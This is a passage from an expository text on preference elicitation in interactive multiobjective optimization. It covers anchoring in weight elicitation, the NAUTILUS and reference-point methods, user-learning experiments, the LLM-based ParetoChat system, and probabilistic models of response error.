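Of 440 recruits, 36 did not finish and the researchers excluded another 84, mostly because their midvalues were out of range or identical, which left 320. If some starts confused people more than others, the remaining groups are not quite comparable.

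### Anchors inside questions about weights

Some methods also include an anchor when they ask for weights. In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the user gives the least important objective 10 points and scores the others upwards from there. In Swing, the user imagines an option that is worst on everything, picks the objective they would most like to improve, gives it 100 points and scores the others downwards. Both methods divide each score by the total to get the weights.

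Suppose a user cares more about safety than speed. In SMART they give speed 10 and safety 20, so the weight on speed is 0.33 and the best policy is C. In Swing they give safety 100 and speed 85, so the weight on speed is 0.46 and the best policy is B. The user ranked the objectives the same way both times, but their scores stayed close to the number each method supplied.

Rezaei and colleagues found this pattern among 146 students in Tehran, who weighted four objectives for choosing between the metro, a taxi and two kinds of bus. Each student used both SMART and Swing, in random order. For 108 of them, the most and least important objectives were the same under both methods. In this group, the most important objective had an average weight of 0.42 under SMART and 0.36 under Swing, and the least important had 0.07 under SMART and 0.13 under Swing.

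This shows that the method changes the weights, but not which weights are right, since nobody knows a student's true weights. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, avoided this problem by using an estimation task that had correct answers. Both methods overstated the small quantities and understated the large ones.

The students in Tehran also used Rezaei's best-worst method. The user compares the most important objective with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important, on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimization then finds the weights that best fit these comparisons. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom objectives were the same in all three methods, the top objective had an average weight of 0.56 and the bottom one 0.06. Rezaei and colleagues regard this wider spread as a sign of less bias,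 because they expect SMART and Swing to compress the weights. But the best-worst method may spread them too far. The ratio between the two averages is about 9, the top of the method's scale, so that scale may be acting as an anchor too.

A related experiment used questions in which the user adjusts one score until two options seem equally good. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, varied which objective appeared in every question. They expected that using the most important objective would raise the weights of the most and least important objectives, and that using the least important would lower them. They report a significant anchoring effect among 336 participants, and a smaller one when the questions used both objectives. This experiment shared a questionnaire with the apartment study, so the two do not independently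 confirm each other.

### Starting below every good option

The NAUTILUS methods, which Kaisa Miettinen, Francisco Ruiz and others have developed since 2010, start from a point that is worse than the available options and improve every objective at each step. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016) describe their shared procedure in *NAUTILUS Framework*. The procedure is easier to follow with two more policies, D = (8, 4), which is slightly slower and safer than A, and E = (5, 7), which is slightly faster and less safe than C.

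The system first shows the nadir point, (3, 3), and the best reachable scores on each objective, which are 9 for speed and 8 for safety. The user decides how many steps to take, say three, and can change this later.

The user then says how they want the scores to improve. They can rank the objectives by how much each needs improving, divide 100 points among them, or give ratios. Suppose this user wants 2 points of speed for every point of safety. The system looks for the Pareto-optimal policy that goes furthest in that direction. For each policy, it takes the smaller of half the gain in speed and the gain in safety, then picks the policy with the largest result. B scores 1.5, D and E score 1, and A and C score 0.

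The system moves only part of the way to B. With n steps left, including the current one, the new point is:

new point = (n − 1)/n × previous point + 1/n × target

With three steps left, this gives two thirds of (3, 3) plus one third of (6, 6), which is (4, 4). No policy has exactly these scores, but at least one is better on both. The system then works out what is still reachable using only policies at least as good as (4, 4) on each objective, and asks the user for a direction again. If the user now wants equal gains, the target is B in both remaining steps.

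| Current point | Best speed still reachable | Best safety still reachable | Policies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 8 | A, B, C, D, E |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 7 | B, D, E |
| (5, 5) | 6 | 7 | B, E |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | B |

Only the last point is a real policy. If a range shrinks too much, the user can go back a step and choose another direction. A variant called E-NAUTILUS computes a large set of Pareto-optimal options in advance and groups similar ones. It then offers one point on the way to the centre of each group, and the user picks one. This suits problems where each new option takes a long time to compute.

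Miettinen and Ruiz give three reasons for starting this way. They cite Buchanan and Corner's finding that the starting point matters, which they attribute to anchoring. They also cite experiments by John Aloysius and colleagues, in which having to make explicit trade-offs made people feel more conflict about the decision, which may put them off using the software. Their last reason is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a user who has to give something up at each step may stop searching too soon.

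The NAUTILUS paper argues that the method's design should reduce anchoring, but reports no experiment with human subjects showing that it does. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to NAUTILUS or to a method that starts from a Pareto-optimal option, varying the starting option within each group, and measuring how much the final choices depend on the starting option.

The method postpones trade-offs but doesn't remove them. In the example, the step from (3, 3) to (4, 4) improves both scores but rules out A and C. This happens whenever a session starts at the nadir point, because an option with the worst score on some objective drops out as soon as that objective improves. The framework also allows a session to start below the nadir point. From (0, 0), the first of three steps towards B leads to (2, 2), and all five policies stay reachable.

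Users may also be reluctant to go back. A user who returns from (5, 5) to (4, 4) to recover D loses a point on both objectives. If people are as averse to losses as Miettinen and Ruiz assume, many users will not want to do this, even though neither (5, 5) nor (4, 4) is a policy they could have.

### Comparing the possible starts

The table below shows what happens when users choose among the three original policies by one simple rule. Users compare everything on the screen with their current option, counting losses double, and move to the best alternative if it is an improvement. When they have no current option, they pick the one with the highest plain weighted sum, which becomes their current option. Users' weights on speed are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last column gives the most utility any user loses by not finishing at their best policy.

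| Session starts with | Finish at A | Finish at B | Finish at C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 8% | 25% | 1.33 |
| B | 33% | 42% | 25% | 1.00 |
| C | 33% | 10% | 57% | 1.29 |
| A, B or C at random | 44% | 20% | 36% | 1.33 |
| A and C together, then B | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.27 |
| A, B and C together | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| The nadir point, then all three | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |

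The correct result is 50%, 10% and 40%. The figures come from the assumed rule, not from measurements of real users, but they show how each design can fail.

A neutral middle option such as B takes no extra effort to show and limits the harm to any one user, because it is never far from what they want. But the bias it introduces is hard to notice. A company that starts every session at B would see 42% of its users choose B, and would probably conclude that they like compromise. Neutral is also hard to define. Sun and colleagues point out that the middle of a scale is the middle in value only for someone whose value curve is a straight line. In their experiment, people who saw no proposal put the middle of the rent scale at about 1,044 euros, so starting at the midpoint of 1,100 euros would have set a slightly high anchor.

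Starting at one extreme leads to the largest losses in the table, and the apartment experiment also suggests that a one-sided start is risky. Showing both extremes together works much better, and the choice between A and C shows whether the weight on speed is above or below 0.455. However, users see no compromise until they have already chosen a side, and under the assumed rule no one ever moves to B, even users for whom it is best. A designer can look for this failure by checking whether intermediate options almost never win in the records. Sun and colleagues also warn that if extreme options are too implausible, people may recognize the attempt to influence them and overcorrect.

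Showing several diverse options at once, including a compromise, avoids making any of them the current option. The user has to read more, though, and the number of options needed to cover the possibilities grows quickly with the number of objectives. Grouping similar options and showing one from each group, as E-NAUTILUS does, keeps the screen manageable. A set can look diverse without being so. If the first screen shows (9, 3), (8.8, 3.2) and (8.6, 3.4), every user will pick a fast policy, and the system will learn almost nothing about how much they value safety. The order on the screen should be random, since the top option could become an anchor.

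Another possibility is to show nothing and ask the user for the first reference point, which is close to the free-search method and to the group that saw no proposal. This works only if the user has some idea of what scores are realistic. A user who asks for (8, 7) may be disappointed by B and compare every later option with a policy that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues note that people tend to trust their own anchors more than those supplied by others, and that removing the analyst's proposal doesn't prevent people from forming their own.

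Starting from the nadir point gives the correct result in the table because every policy is a gain from there, so counting losses double changes nothing. This holds only if users value gains in proportion to their size. If they value a gain by its square root, a gain of 6 on one objective counts for less than two gains of 3, and a user who starts at (3, 3) will choose B at any weight between 0.23 and 0.71. The nadir point then favours balanced options much more strongly than the true weights justify. Starting there also takes longer, since users see several points they cannot have before they reach one they can. The session fails if the user reaches the last step and now wants a policy that was ruled out two steps earlier.

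A random start lets the designer measure anchoring across users, because if final choices vary with the start, it must have influenced them. It doesn't protect the individual user, who may still begin at the worst place. If the effect is as large as the one for rent in the apartment experiment, a comparison of two starts needs roughly 45 users at each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A designer with only a few users can get some of the same benefit by changing the current option during the session. Rezaei and colleagues describe a version of this called rotating the reference point, which Tuomas Lahtinen and colleagues developed for another method based on trade-offs. The session log should always record the start so that others can later check whether it influenced the result.

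## Letting the user learn what is achievable

A well-chosen first screen limits the influence of the starting option, but the user still doesn't know how much safety they would lose with a faster policy. They base their first aims on guesswork or on other cars they have driven, and often revise those aims once they see which combinations of scores exist.

Users can revise their aims without changing their values, because they learn what is achievable. Take the five policies from the previous section, A = (9, 3), B = (6, 6), C = (3, 8), D = (8, 4) and E = (5, 7), and a user whose weight on speed is 0.45. The best policy for this user is E, worth 6.1, just ahead of B at 6.0. A user who knows only that speed goes up to 9 and safety up to 8 will sensibly ask for (9, 8), which no policy offers. By the end of the session they may ask for (5, 7), although their weight on speed has not changed. Preference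 drift can change a user's aims in the same way, but in that case their early answers are out of date.

In 2008, Kaisa Miettinen, Francisco Ruiz and Andrzej Wierzbicki divided interactive optimization into two phases. In the *learning phase*, the user explores widely to find out which objectives conflict, how realistic their wishes are, and which region of options interests them. In the *decision phase*, they search that region for the option they like best. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, recommend judging methods separately in the two phases because the user's goal differs between them. A method that narrows the options quickly is useful in the decision phase but can cut the learning phase short. *Designing empirical experiments to compare interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (2022) notes that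 the phases can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Miettinen and colleagues write that a user can alternate between them.

### Asking for (9, 8)

In Wierzbicki's reference-point method, the user's aims form the reference point. The system returns the nearest achievable options, and the user adjusts the aims. The system needs a rule for "nearest", and the usual one is an *achievement function*. For a policy with scores z₁ and z₂ and aims r₁ and r₂, it is:

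s = min[v₁(z₁ − r₁), v₂(z₂ − r₂)] + ρ[v₁(z₁ − r₁) + v₂(z₂ − r₂)]

The system picks the policy with the largest s. The first part depends only on the objective that falls furthest short of its aim. If every score exceeds its aim, this part is positive and the system maximizes the surplus, so setting an aim too low does no harm. The factors v₁ and v₂ put the objectives on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its range, and do not represent what the user values. Speed has a range of 6 and safety a range of 5, which are close enough that setting both factors to 1 gives the same choices here.

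The second part, where ρ is a very small number such as 0.0001, breaks ties. Suppose a sixth policy scored (6, 5) and the user asked for exactly those scores. That policy and B would both have a worst shortfall of zero, so without the second part the system might return the sixth policy, although B is safer and just as fast.

The table gives the first part of s for each policy. The user starts by asking for (9, 8) and then lowers one aim.

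| Policy | Aims (9, 8) | Speed aim lowered: (6, 8) | Safety aim lowered: (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 3) | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| B = (6, 6) | **−3** | −2 | −3 |
| C = (3, 8) | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| D = (8, 4) | −4 | −4 | **−1** |
| E = (5, 7) | −4 | **−1** | −4 |

The system answers the first request with B. The user learns little from one option, so the method also shifts each aim in turn and solves the problem again, which gives one more option than there are objectives. Suppose each shift equals the distance between the aims and B, √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Lowering the speed aim by that much gives (5.4, 8), and the nearest policy is E. Lowering the safety aim instead gives (9, 4.4), and the nearest policy is D.

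The user now sees B, D and E, and can work out that among these policies each extra point of speed means one less point of safety. If they decide that safety matters more, they lower the speed aim to 6. The system returns E, which is only 1 point short on each objective. The new shift is about 1.4, and the shifted aims return E again and B. The options move closer together as the aims become realistic, so the method moves from the learning phase to the decision phase without an explicit switch.

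This can also happen too early. A user who sees E and types in (5, 7) as the next aim has learned to ask for what they were shown. They will get a shift of zero and see E three times. The system should then offer something further away, such as C.

The achievement function can single out options that a weighted sum cannot. A, D, B and E lie on a straight line, so a weighted sum ranks B or D first only at a weight of exactly 0.50, where all four tie. A user of the reference-point method can get any of them by setting its scores as their aims. The aims therefore don't translate directly into a weight, and a system must also ask comparison questions to estimate one.

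### What participants learned in Jyväskylä's experiments

A research group at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland has run two experiments comparing interactive methods. Both used a sustainable development problem whose three objectives were social, economic and environmental indicators.

In *Designing empirical experiments to compare interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, 16 students and researchers took the role of a Finnish policymaker. Each used the reference-point method and a method called NIMBUS, in random order. A NIMBUS user looks at one option and says whether each objective should improve, improve up to a stated level, stay as it is, be allowed to worsen to a stated limit, or be allowed to change freely. The participants rated each method on 7-point scales for mental effort, how well it captured their preferences, and satisfaction.

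None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. But when participants compared the methods directly, 13 of the 16 said they had learned most about the problem with NIMBUS. If the methods taught equally well, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Five of the 13 mentioned that they could see the trade-offs and save solutions, and another five mentioned a growing understanding of how the objectives were related. Nine participants found the reference-point method easier to use. So the easier method may teach less, although no test checked what participants thought they had learned.

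In the second, larger experiment, 164 economics and business students in Málaga each used one of three methods (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024, *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*). The third method was E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a point worse than every good option. The students answered some questions after the first and fourth rounds and the rest at the end. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, and the p-values test whether the three groups differ.

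| | E-NAUTILUS (64 students) | NIMBUS (44) | Reference point (56) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know more about the problem", round 1 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 4.91 | 0.29 |
| The same, round 4 | 5.23 | 5.21 | 4.74 | 0.41 |
| Clear idea of which scores can occur together | 5.51 | 5.20 | 5.06 | 0.18 |
| Easy to explore different trade-offs | 5.25 | 4.80 | 4.40 | 0.01 |
| Felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 | <0.001 |
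| Thought the final solution was the best one | 4.33 | 5.05 | 4.28 | 0.04 |
| Some solutions were surprising | 69% | 43% | 64% | not given |
| Started again from the beginning | 9% | 43% | 18% | not given |

Students' answers to the direct questions about learning do not distinguish the methods. In round 4 students still agreed that they knew more than before, which suggests that learning had not stopped. But about 45% of the NIMBUS group and 36% of the reference-point group had already finished by then, so the round-4 answers come only from the remaining students.

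One question about learning had a right answer, which was that the economic and environmental objectives conflicted most. All three groups rated that conflict at about 4 out of 5 and the other pairs at about 3. Afsar and colleagues count this as learning. However, the students had received detailed information about the problem two weeks earlier, and many people would expect the economy and the environment to conflict anyway. Asking the same question before the session would have shown whether the students learned this during it.

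After rounds 1 and 4, students also explained what they hoped to achieve with the preferences they had just given. Both times they wanted either to improve a favourite objective or to find a balance, and by round 4 they were mostly fine-tuning. This fits the idea that people learn what is available while their broad goals stay the same. But someone can say "I want to improve the economy" in both rounds and accept very different amounts of environmental damage in each.

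Afsar and colleagues conclude that a method like E-NAUTILUS suits the learning phase and one like NIMBUS suits the decision phase. The evidence for using E-NAUTILUS in the learning phase is fairly good, because its users found exploring easier and were much less tired, even though they spent longer on the task. The evidence for using NIMBUS in the decision phase is mostly that its users were more confident in their final solution. Afsar and colleagues also say that NIMBUS gave a clearer picture of the options close to the final one, but the ratings on that question were 5.46 for NIMBUS and 5.52 for E-NAUTILUS. No student switched from one method to the other, so the recommended combination remains untested.

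The experiment also doesn't show how far students' aims move, because Afsar and colleagues did not analyse the solutions students visited along the way, leaving that for later work. A record of each student's successive reference points would show whether aims move a long way in the first rounds and then settle, as the division into two phases implies.

### Do preferences settle with experience?

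In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed a more general account of such learning, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He argued that people have stable preferences, but that their first choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and reflect those preferences poorly. With practice, feedback and real consequences, their choices become consistent and reveal their preferences. If Plott is right, a user's early answers in an elicitation session are partly practice and less reliable than later ones.

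Several experiments on repeated choice support him. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects, described earlier, became more consistent with practice. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) studied the gap between what people will pay for a mug and what they demand to give one up, which economists often attribute to loss aversion. The gap disappeared when subjects had training and practice rounds and answered anonymously. In *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006), Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that repeated choices between gambles moved closer to standard theory, and did so more when subjects saw how each gamble turned out than when they only had time to think.

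Choices can also settle because the task has influenced them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) tested this in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, where people bid repeatedly for lotteries. Bids tended to follow the prices people had seen in earlier rounds, an effect known as *shaping*. A person whose bids have settled near the market price looks just as consistent as one who has discovered a preference.

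Greater consistency with practice is therefore evidence that early answers are noisier. Both accounts predict this, so it isn't evidence that the later answers were there to be discovered. The accounts differ on whether users who begin at A and users who begin at C should end up with similar policies. They should if users discover their preferences, but not if the session shapes those preferences.

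An elicitation session also lacks some of the conditions that Plott considered necessary. The user gets practice, and feedback about which scores are available, but doesn't ride in the car and so never learns what a safety score of 4 is like on a wet road. In the Málaga experiment, students took about 15 minutes to complete the whole task, including the questionnaire. Users can learn a trade-off in that time, but possibly not how much they mind it.

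### How much early answers should count

Whether to keep an early answer depends partly on the kind of answer. The request for (9, 8) gives almost no information about the user's weights, since nearly everyone would like the best of both. A model of the user's preferences should ignore it. But the answer "A over B" compares two options that were both on the screen. If the user's utility depends only on the scores, learning later that D and E exist doesn't make this answer wrong.

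Early comparisons may still deserve less weight because people make more mistakes at first. If people err 20% of the time early on and 10% later, an early answer multiplies the odds in favour of the preference it states by 4 (0.80/0.20), and a late answer multiplies them by 9 (0.90/0.10). Two early answers that agree multiply the odds by 16, so they count for somewhat more than one late answer. If learning only makes people more accurate, the early answers are worth keeping at this reduced weight.

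If the user's values have changed, giving early answers less weight is not enough, because even the careful ones reflect values the user no longer holds. A practical check is to repeat a few early comparisons once the user has seen the range of options. The system should discard the other early answers if most of the repeated ones reverse, and keep them if few do. The later section on telling error from change covers methods that check for change continuously.

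Some interactive methods avoid the question by starting afresh in each round. Miettinen and colleagues say that the user's successive reference points need not be consistent with each other, because the method doesn't combine them into one utility function. The survey by Afsar and colleagues supports treating preferences as local because the tradeoff a person will accept depends on which part of the Pareto-optimal set they are looking at. A user at A may ask for more safety and less speed, and the same user at C may ask for the reverse. Anyone with a weight on speed between 1/3 and 0.50 would make both requests, since E is their best policy, even though the requests look contradictory. A system that discards old requests won't treat such pairs as a contradiction, but it also can't use them together to narrow the weight to that range.

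The type of question can change as the user learns. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, surveyed 328 people about conversations with a recommendation system. Participants saw eight scenarios in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to specific, and chose the reply they would prefer. Early on, most wanted questions about attributes, such as the type of film. Once wishes were specific, most preferred to choose between particular items. In the driving example, this would mean asking for aims first and offering a choice such as B against E later. The study measured which questions people like in invented conversations and did not test which ones produce accurate answers. Still, the order makes sense because early aims help steer the search and late comparisons help estimate weights.

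A designer can test a weighting rule on simulated users before using it with people. Afsar and colleagues describe artificial decision makers that combine core preferences, which never change, with a current context, which depends on what the simulated user has just seen. Another design imitates learning by narrowing the range of directions that the simulated user will search. A rule that drops early answers should do little harm with users like these, whose core preferences are fixed. If the designer makes the core preferences change halfway through, the rule should do much better than keeping every answer.

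### Going back to earlier options

Users who are still learning will pass over options they later want. Korhonen and colleagues saw students reject a washing machine and then choose it a round later. If a system rules options out as it goes, users can't return to them. In the Málaga experiment, students rated the ease of returning to previous solutions 5.35 with E-NAUTILUS, 5.02 with NIMBUS and 4.11 with the reference-point method. Yet 43% of NIMBUS users restarted the process at least once. Afsar and colleagues suspect that some of them had not understood which classifications were valid.

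The simplest remedy is to keep a numbered list of every option shown and let the user save favourites and compare them side by side. *ParetoChat* is a recent system built around such a list. The user types requests in ordinary language, and a language model translates each one into settings for an optimization program, such as weights or a reference point. The system then shows the resulting option, explains how it interpreted the request, and adds the option to the session's history. Users can save or reject an option, return to an earlier one, or ask for something between two of them.

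To answer a request for something "in between", the system can restrict the search to scores between those of the two options, but it may then miss a better option outside those limits. Suppose a policy scores 5 on both speed and safety, and the user asks for speed between 4 and 5.5 and safety between 4 and 6. The system could return that policy even though B, which is outside the limits, is better on both. To guard against this, the system can check each such result against the full set and show any better option as well.

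Its developer, Gökhan Ceyhan of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested the system on standard optimization problems with two to four objectives. A second language model played the user and could look up the exact value of any option it had seen. Ceyhan did 30 runs for each type of problem and compared the results with those of NIMBUS and the reference-point method. He measured quality by the *value gap*, which is the difference in value between the chosen option and the best one, divided by the difference between the best and worst Pareto-optimal options.

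With ParetoChat, the simulated user looked at 5 to 7 options on average, compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods, partly because ParetoChat shows one option per round and the others show several. When the simulated user's values followed a weighted sum, ParetoChat's quality was competitive. Its quality gap on two-objective problems was 0.8%, compared with 1.0% for NIMBUS and 2.8% for the reference-point method. When the values followed a curve, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. With three objectives, its gap was 3.3%, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method.

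These results provide little evidence on whether returning to earlier options helps people. The simulated user never misjudged an option and kept a record of its favourite so far. Its values also stayed fixed, so it had no reason to reconsider anything it had rejected. Ceyhan didn't run a version without the history for comparison.

Two logged sessions with real courier data come closer to showing how users' aims change. In one, the user asked for a balanced assignment of orders to couriers, then for the lowest delivery delay, then for the shortest pickup time. After seeing these extremes, they asked for options between trials 2 and 3, between 3 and 4, and between 3 and 5, each time moving closer to the shortest pickup time. They then asked for another option around trial 4, which had a delivery delay of 158 minutes, compared with 230 for the option just before it. The requests follow the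 order that the two phases predict, with one change of direction, but they come from a single session.

The other session shows a risk in inferring what users want from session logs, as Ceyhan plans to do. The user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. The system gave delay a weight of 0.8 twice and then 0.9, and gave it absolute priority only when the user named the method that does so. Anyone who took those settings as the user's preferences would conclude that the user had come to care more about delay, when the user had wanted the same thing all along. The log should therefore keep the user's words next to the system's settings.

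### Deciding that learning is over

Miettinen and colleagues list three ways for a session to end: the user finds an option they want, the user gets tired, or an algorithm's stopping rule takes effect, in which case the system should check that the user agrees. None of these shows that the user has learned enough. Of the 44 NIMBUS users in Málaga, 40 said they stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution, but nearly half of the 44 finished before the fourth round. We would see the same results if users had stopped prematurely, as described earlier.

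A minimum number of rounds is easy to impose. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to complete at least 15 rounds, instead of letting it stop after about seven, the share of runs that found the best option on three-objective problems rose from 1 in 30 to 9 in 30, and the value gap fell from 4.2% to 1.7%. On four-objective problems, the gap fell from 6.5% to 3.6%. But the simulated user was a language model, and a person made to continue may get bored and start clicking at random.

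It is better to look for signs that the user has learned. One is a small gap between the user's aims and the options returned. In the example, the worst shortfall fell from 3 at (9, 8) to 1 at (6, 8). If it stays small for two or three rounds, the user probably has a realistic idea of what is available, unless they are copying scores from the screen. Another sign is that the user has seen a strong option for each objective. A user who has only seen B, D and E doesn't know that C exists.

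The most direct test is to ask for a prediction. Before showing D, the system can ask the user what safety score they expect from a policy with a speed of 8. An answer near 4 means the user understands the trade-off in that region, while an answer of 7 means the next few comparisons will probably reflect a misunderstanding. The question takes a few seconds and, unlike a rating of how much someone has learned, has a right answer. If a user in the decision phase gets such a question badly wrong or finds an option surprising, the system should widen the range of options again and return to the learning phase.

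## Choosing a model of how answers go wrong

Users who know what is available still give some answers that don't match their preferences. A response model gives the probability that an answer is wrong, which the system needs in order to use the answer. The earlier calculation of error rates from reversals used the simplest model, in which every answer has the same chance of being wrong. Most other models make this chance depend on the *utility gap*, Δ, the utility of one option minus that of the other. For A against B, the gap is 6w − 3, where w is the weight on speed, so it is 0.12 at w = 0.52 and 2.4 at w = 0.90.

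Every model below assumes that the answers are based on a fixed utility function. A later section discusses the objection that there may not be one.

### The formulas

With a *constant error rate* e, the user picks the worse option equally often in every query:

P(A over B) = 1 − e if Δ > 0, and e if Δ < 0

This describes a person who always knows which option they prefer but sometimes clicks the wrong one, whether the choice is easy or hard.

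The *probit* model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people get a slightly different impression of the same thing each time they judge it. A person's impression of an option is its true utility plus a random amount from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and they choose the option that seems better at that moment:

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. A comparison combines two impressions, so if each has a standard deviation of s, then σ = √2 × s. Published noise levels are therefore not always comparable. Zintgraf and colleagues add noise to each option, while *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) adds it to the gap between two options.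 A noise level of 0.1 on each option is equivalent to about 0.14 on the gap.

The *logit* model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, replaces the bell curve with a slightly lopsided one, the Gumbel distribution, which leads to a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not an error rate. AI researchers call a person who follows the formula *Boltzmann-rational*. When β is zero the person answers at random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. Wang and colleagues show that the curve for β = 1.8 stays within about 2 percentage points of the curve for σ = 1.

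Either curve can include a *lapse rate* λ, the share of queries that the user answers without looking:

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)F(Δ)

F is the probit or the logit formula. Half of the random clicks land on the worse option, so the error rate never falls below λ/2.

Noise may also grow with the difficulty of the comparison. One measure of difficulty is the size of the trade-off, d = w|Δspeed| + (1 − w)|Δsafety|, where Δ is the difference between the two options. Suppose σ = d/3. A and B differ by 3 points on both objectives, so σ is 1. A and D = (8, 4) differ by 1 point on each, so σ is 1/3. This person finds it harder to weigh a large gain against a large loss than a small gain against a small loss.

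The last model, which Duncan Luce proposed in 1956, has an *indifference threshold* δ. The person prefers A only if Δ is greater than δ, and notices no difference if Δ is between −δ and δ. Differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. With a threshold of 0.5, a user whose weight on speed is 0.60 cannot tell A (worth 6.6) from D (6.4), or D from B (6.0), but does prefer A to B. If the system requires an answer, a user who notices no difference has to guess.

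A threshold model and a noise model can both describe the same person. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* by Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), a fictional user named Alice compares 19 pairs of room temperatures. With a threshold, she can't tell 15 degrees from 19, or 19 from 21. With probit noise and no way to say "no difference", she gets those two pairs wrong and the other 17 right. A "no difference" button can therefore give information where a forced choice would give errors. If a user with a threshold of 0.5 pressed it for A and B, their weight on speed would have to be between 0.42 and 0.58.

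The table gives the probability that the user chooses the better option, with e = 0.10, σ = 1, β = 1.8, λ = 0.10 and δ = 0.5. The last column pairs B with a policy that scores (5, 5), which is worse on both objectives.

| Response model | A over B, w = 0.52 | A over B, w = 0.90 | A over D, w = 0.90 | B over (5, 5), any w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probit | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
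| Logit | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Probit with lapses | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Logit with lapses | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Noise grows with difficulty | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Threshold, guessing below it | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Where the models disagree

The models differ most on near-ties. At a weight of 0.52, the answer is 90% reliable under a constant error rate but little better than a coin toss under all the other models. A system that assumes constant error will therefore infer far too much from answers to close questions.

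The probit and logit models make similar predictions until the gap is very wide. For A against C, a user with a weight of 0.90 has a gap of 4.9. The probit model predicts a wrong answer about once in 2 million queries, and the logit model about once in 6,800. Adding a lapse rate of 0.10 raises both to about once in 20. Without lapses in the model, the system treats one stray click on an easy question as strong evidence for a different weight when it updates its beliefs.

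The models also differ in how much users lose through errors. The expected loss from one answer is the gap times the chance of an error. Under the probit model with σ = 1, it peaks at 0.17 points when the gap is about 0.75, then falls because users rarely get wide gaps wrong. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* that under probit noise this loss stays below a fixed multiple of the noise level, whatever the options. Under a constant error rate of 0.10, the expected loss grows in proportion to the gap, from 0.24 points at a gap of 2.4 to 0.49 at a gap of 4.9.

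The last two columns of the table show a weakness of the plain probit and logit models, which depend only on the gap. They predict that users will choose the (5, 5) policy over B about 15% of the time, although it is worse in every respect and few attentive people would choose it. When noise grows with the trade-off, this error almost disappears, and choosing between A and D becomes as easy as choosing between A and B.

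A designer who wants such a model still has to decide what makes a comparison difficult. Lin and colleagues report response times from pilot studies at Meta that don't clearly support using the number of objectives as the measure of difficulty. Participants took 8.6 seconds on average to compare outcomes with four objectives, 8.8 and 12.7 seconds in two studies with six, and 7.8 and 10.7 seconds in two with nine.

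### Noise and the scale of utility

Choices depend only on the ratio of utility to noise, so no number of queries can separate the two. If one user's utilities and noise are both ten times as large as another's, Δ/σ is the same for both, and they give every answer with the same probability. Benavoli and Azzimonti deal with this by estimating the utility function divided by σ. Wang and colleagues point out a related problem in the logit model. Multiplying all utilities by 10 while leaving β unchanged changes the predicted probabilities, even though the ranking of the options stays the same.

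In the running example the weights add up to 1, which fixes the unit of utility, so σ can be measured in that unit. In practice, a short session still can't separate the noise from the weight. A user with a weight of 0.90 and σ = 3 chooses A over B 79% of the time, and so does a user with a weight of 0.63 and σ = 1. Only other pairs can distinguish these users. The first chooses B over C 80% of the time and the second 88%, a difference too small for a dozen queries to reveal.

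If the system assumes σ = 1 for everyone, it will mistake the careless user with strong views for a careful user with moderate ones. For now this does no harm, because A is the best of the three policies at both weights. But if a new policy with scores of (7, 8) became available, the system would recommend it even though the careless user would still prefer A.

Leaving the scale open also slows down learning. Wang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to noise-free answers from a simulated user who counted one objective twice as much as the other. The method started with independent priors on the two weights, although only their ratio affects the answers. Learning the ratio exactly would have made the weights perfectly correlated in the posterior. Their correlation was 0.75 after 20 comparisons and 0.85 after 40, and it took about 100 to reach 0.95. Until then, many plausible pairs of weights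 had the wrong ratio. Making the weights add up to 1 avoids this problem.

### What response times add

Choices don't show which option a person prefers unless we assume something about the shape of the noise. Suppose a user compares A and B 100 times and picks A 55 times. If the noise is symmetric, A has the higher utility. But suppose A seemed better by 0.5 on those 55 occasions, and B seemed better by 3 on the other 45. B is then better by about 1.1 on average, so it has the higher utility even though the user chose it less often.

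Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time will tell* that response times can reveal which option a user prefers. They rely on the finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the lopsided case, the user would choose B quickly and A slowly. If, for every time limit t, at least as many of the answers given in under t seconds were for A as for B, then the user prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise.

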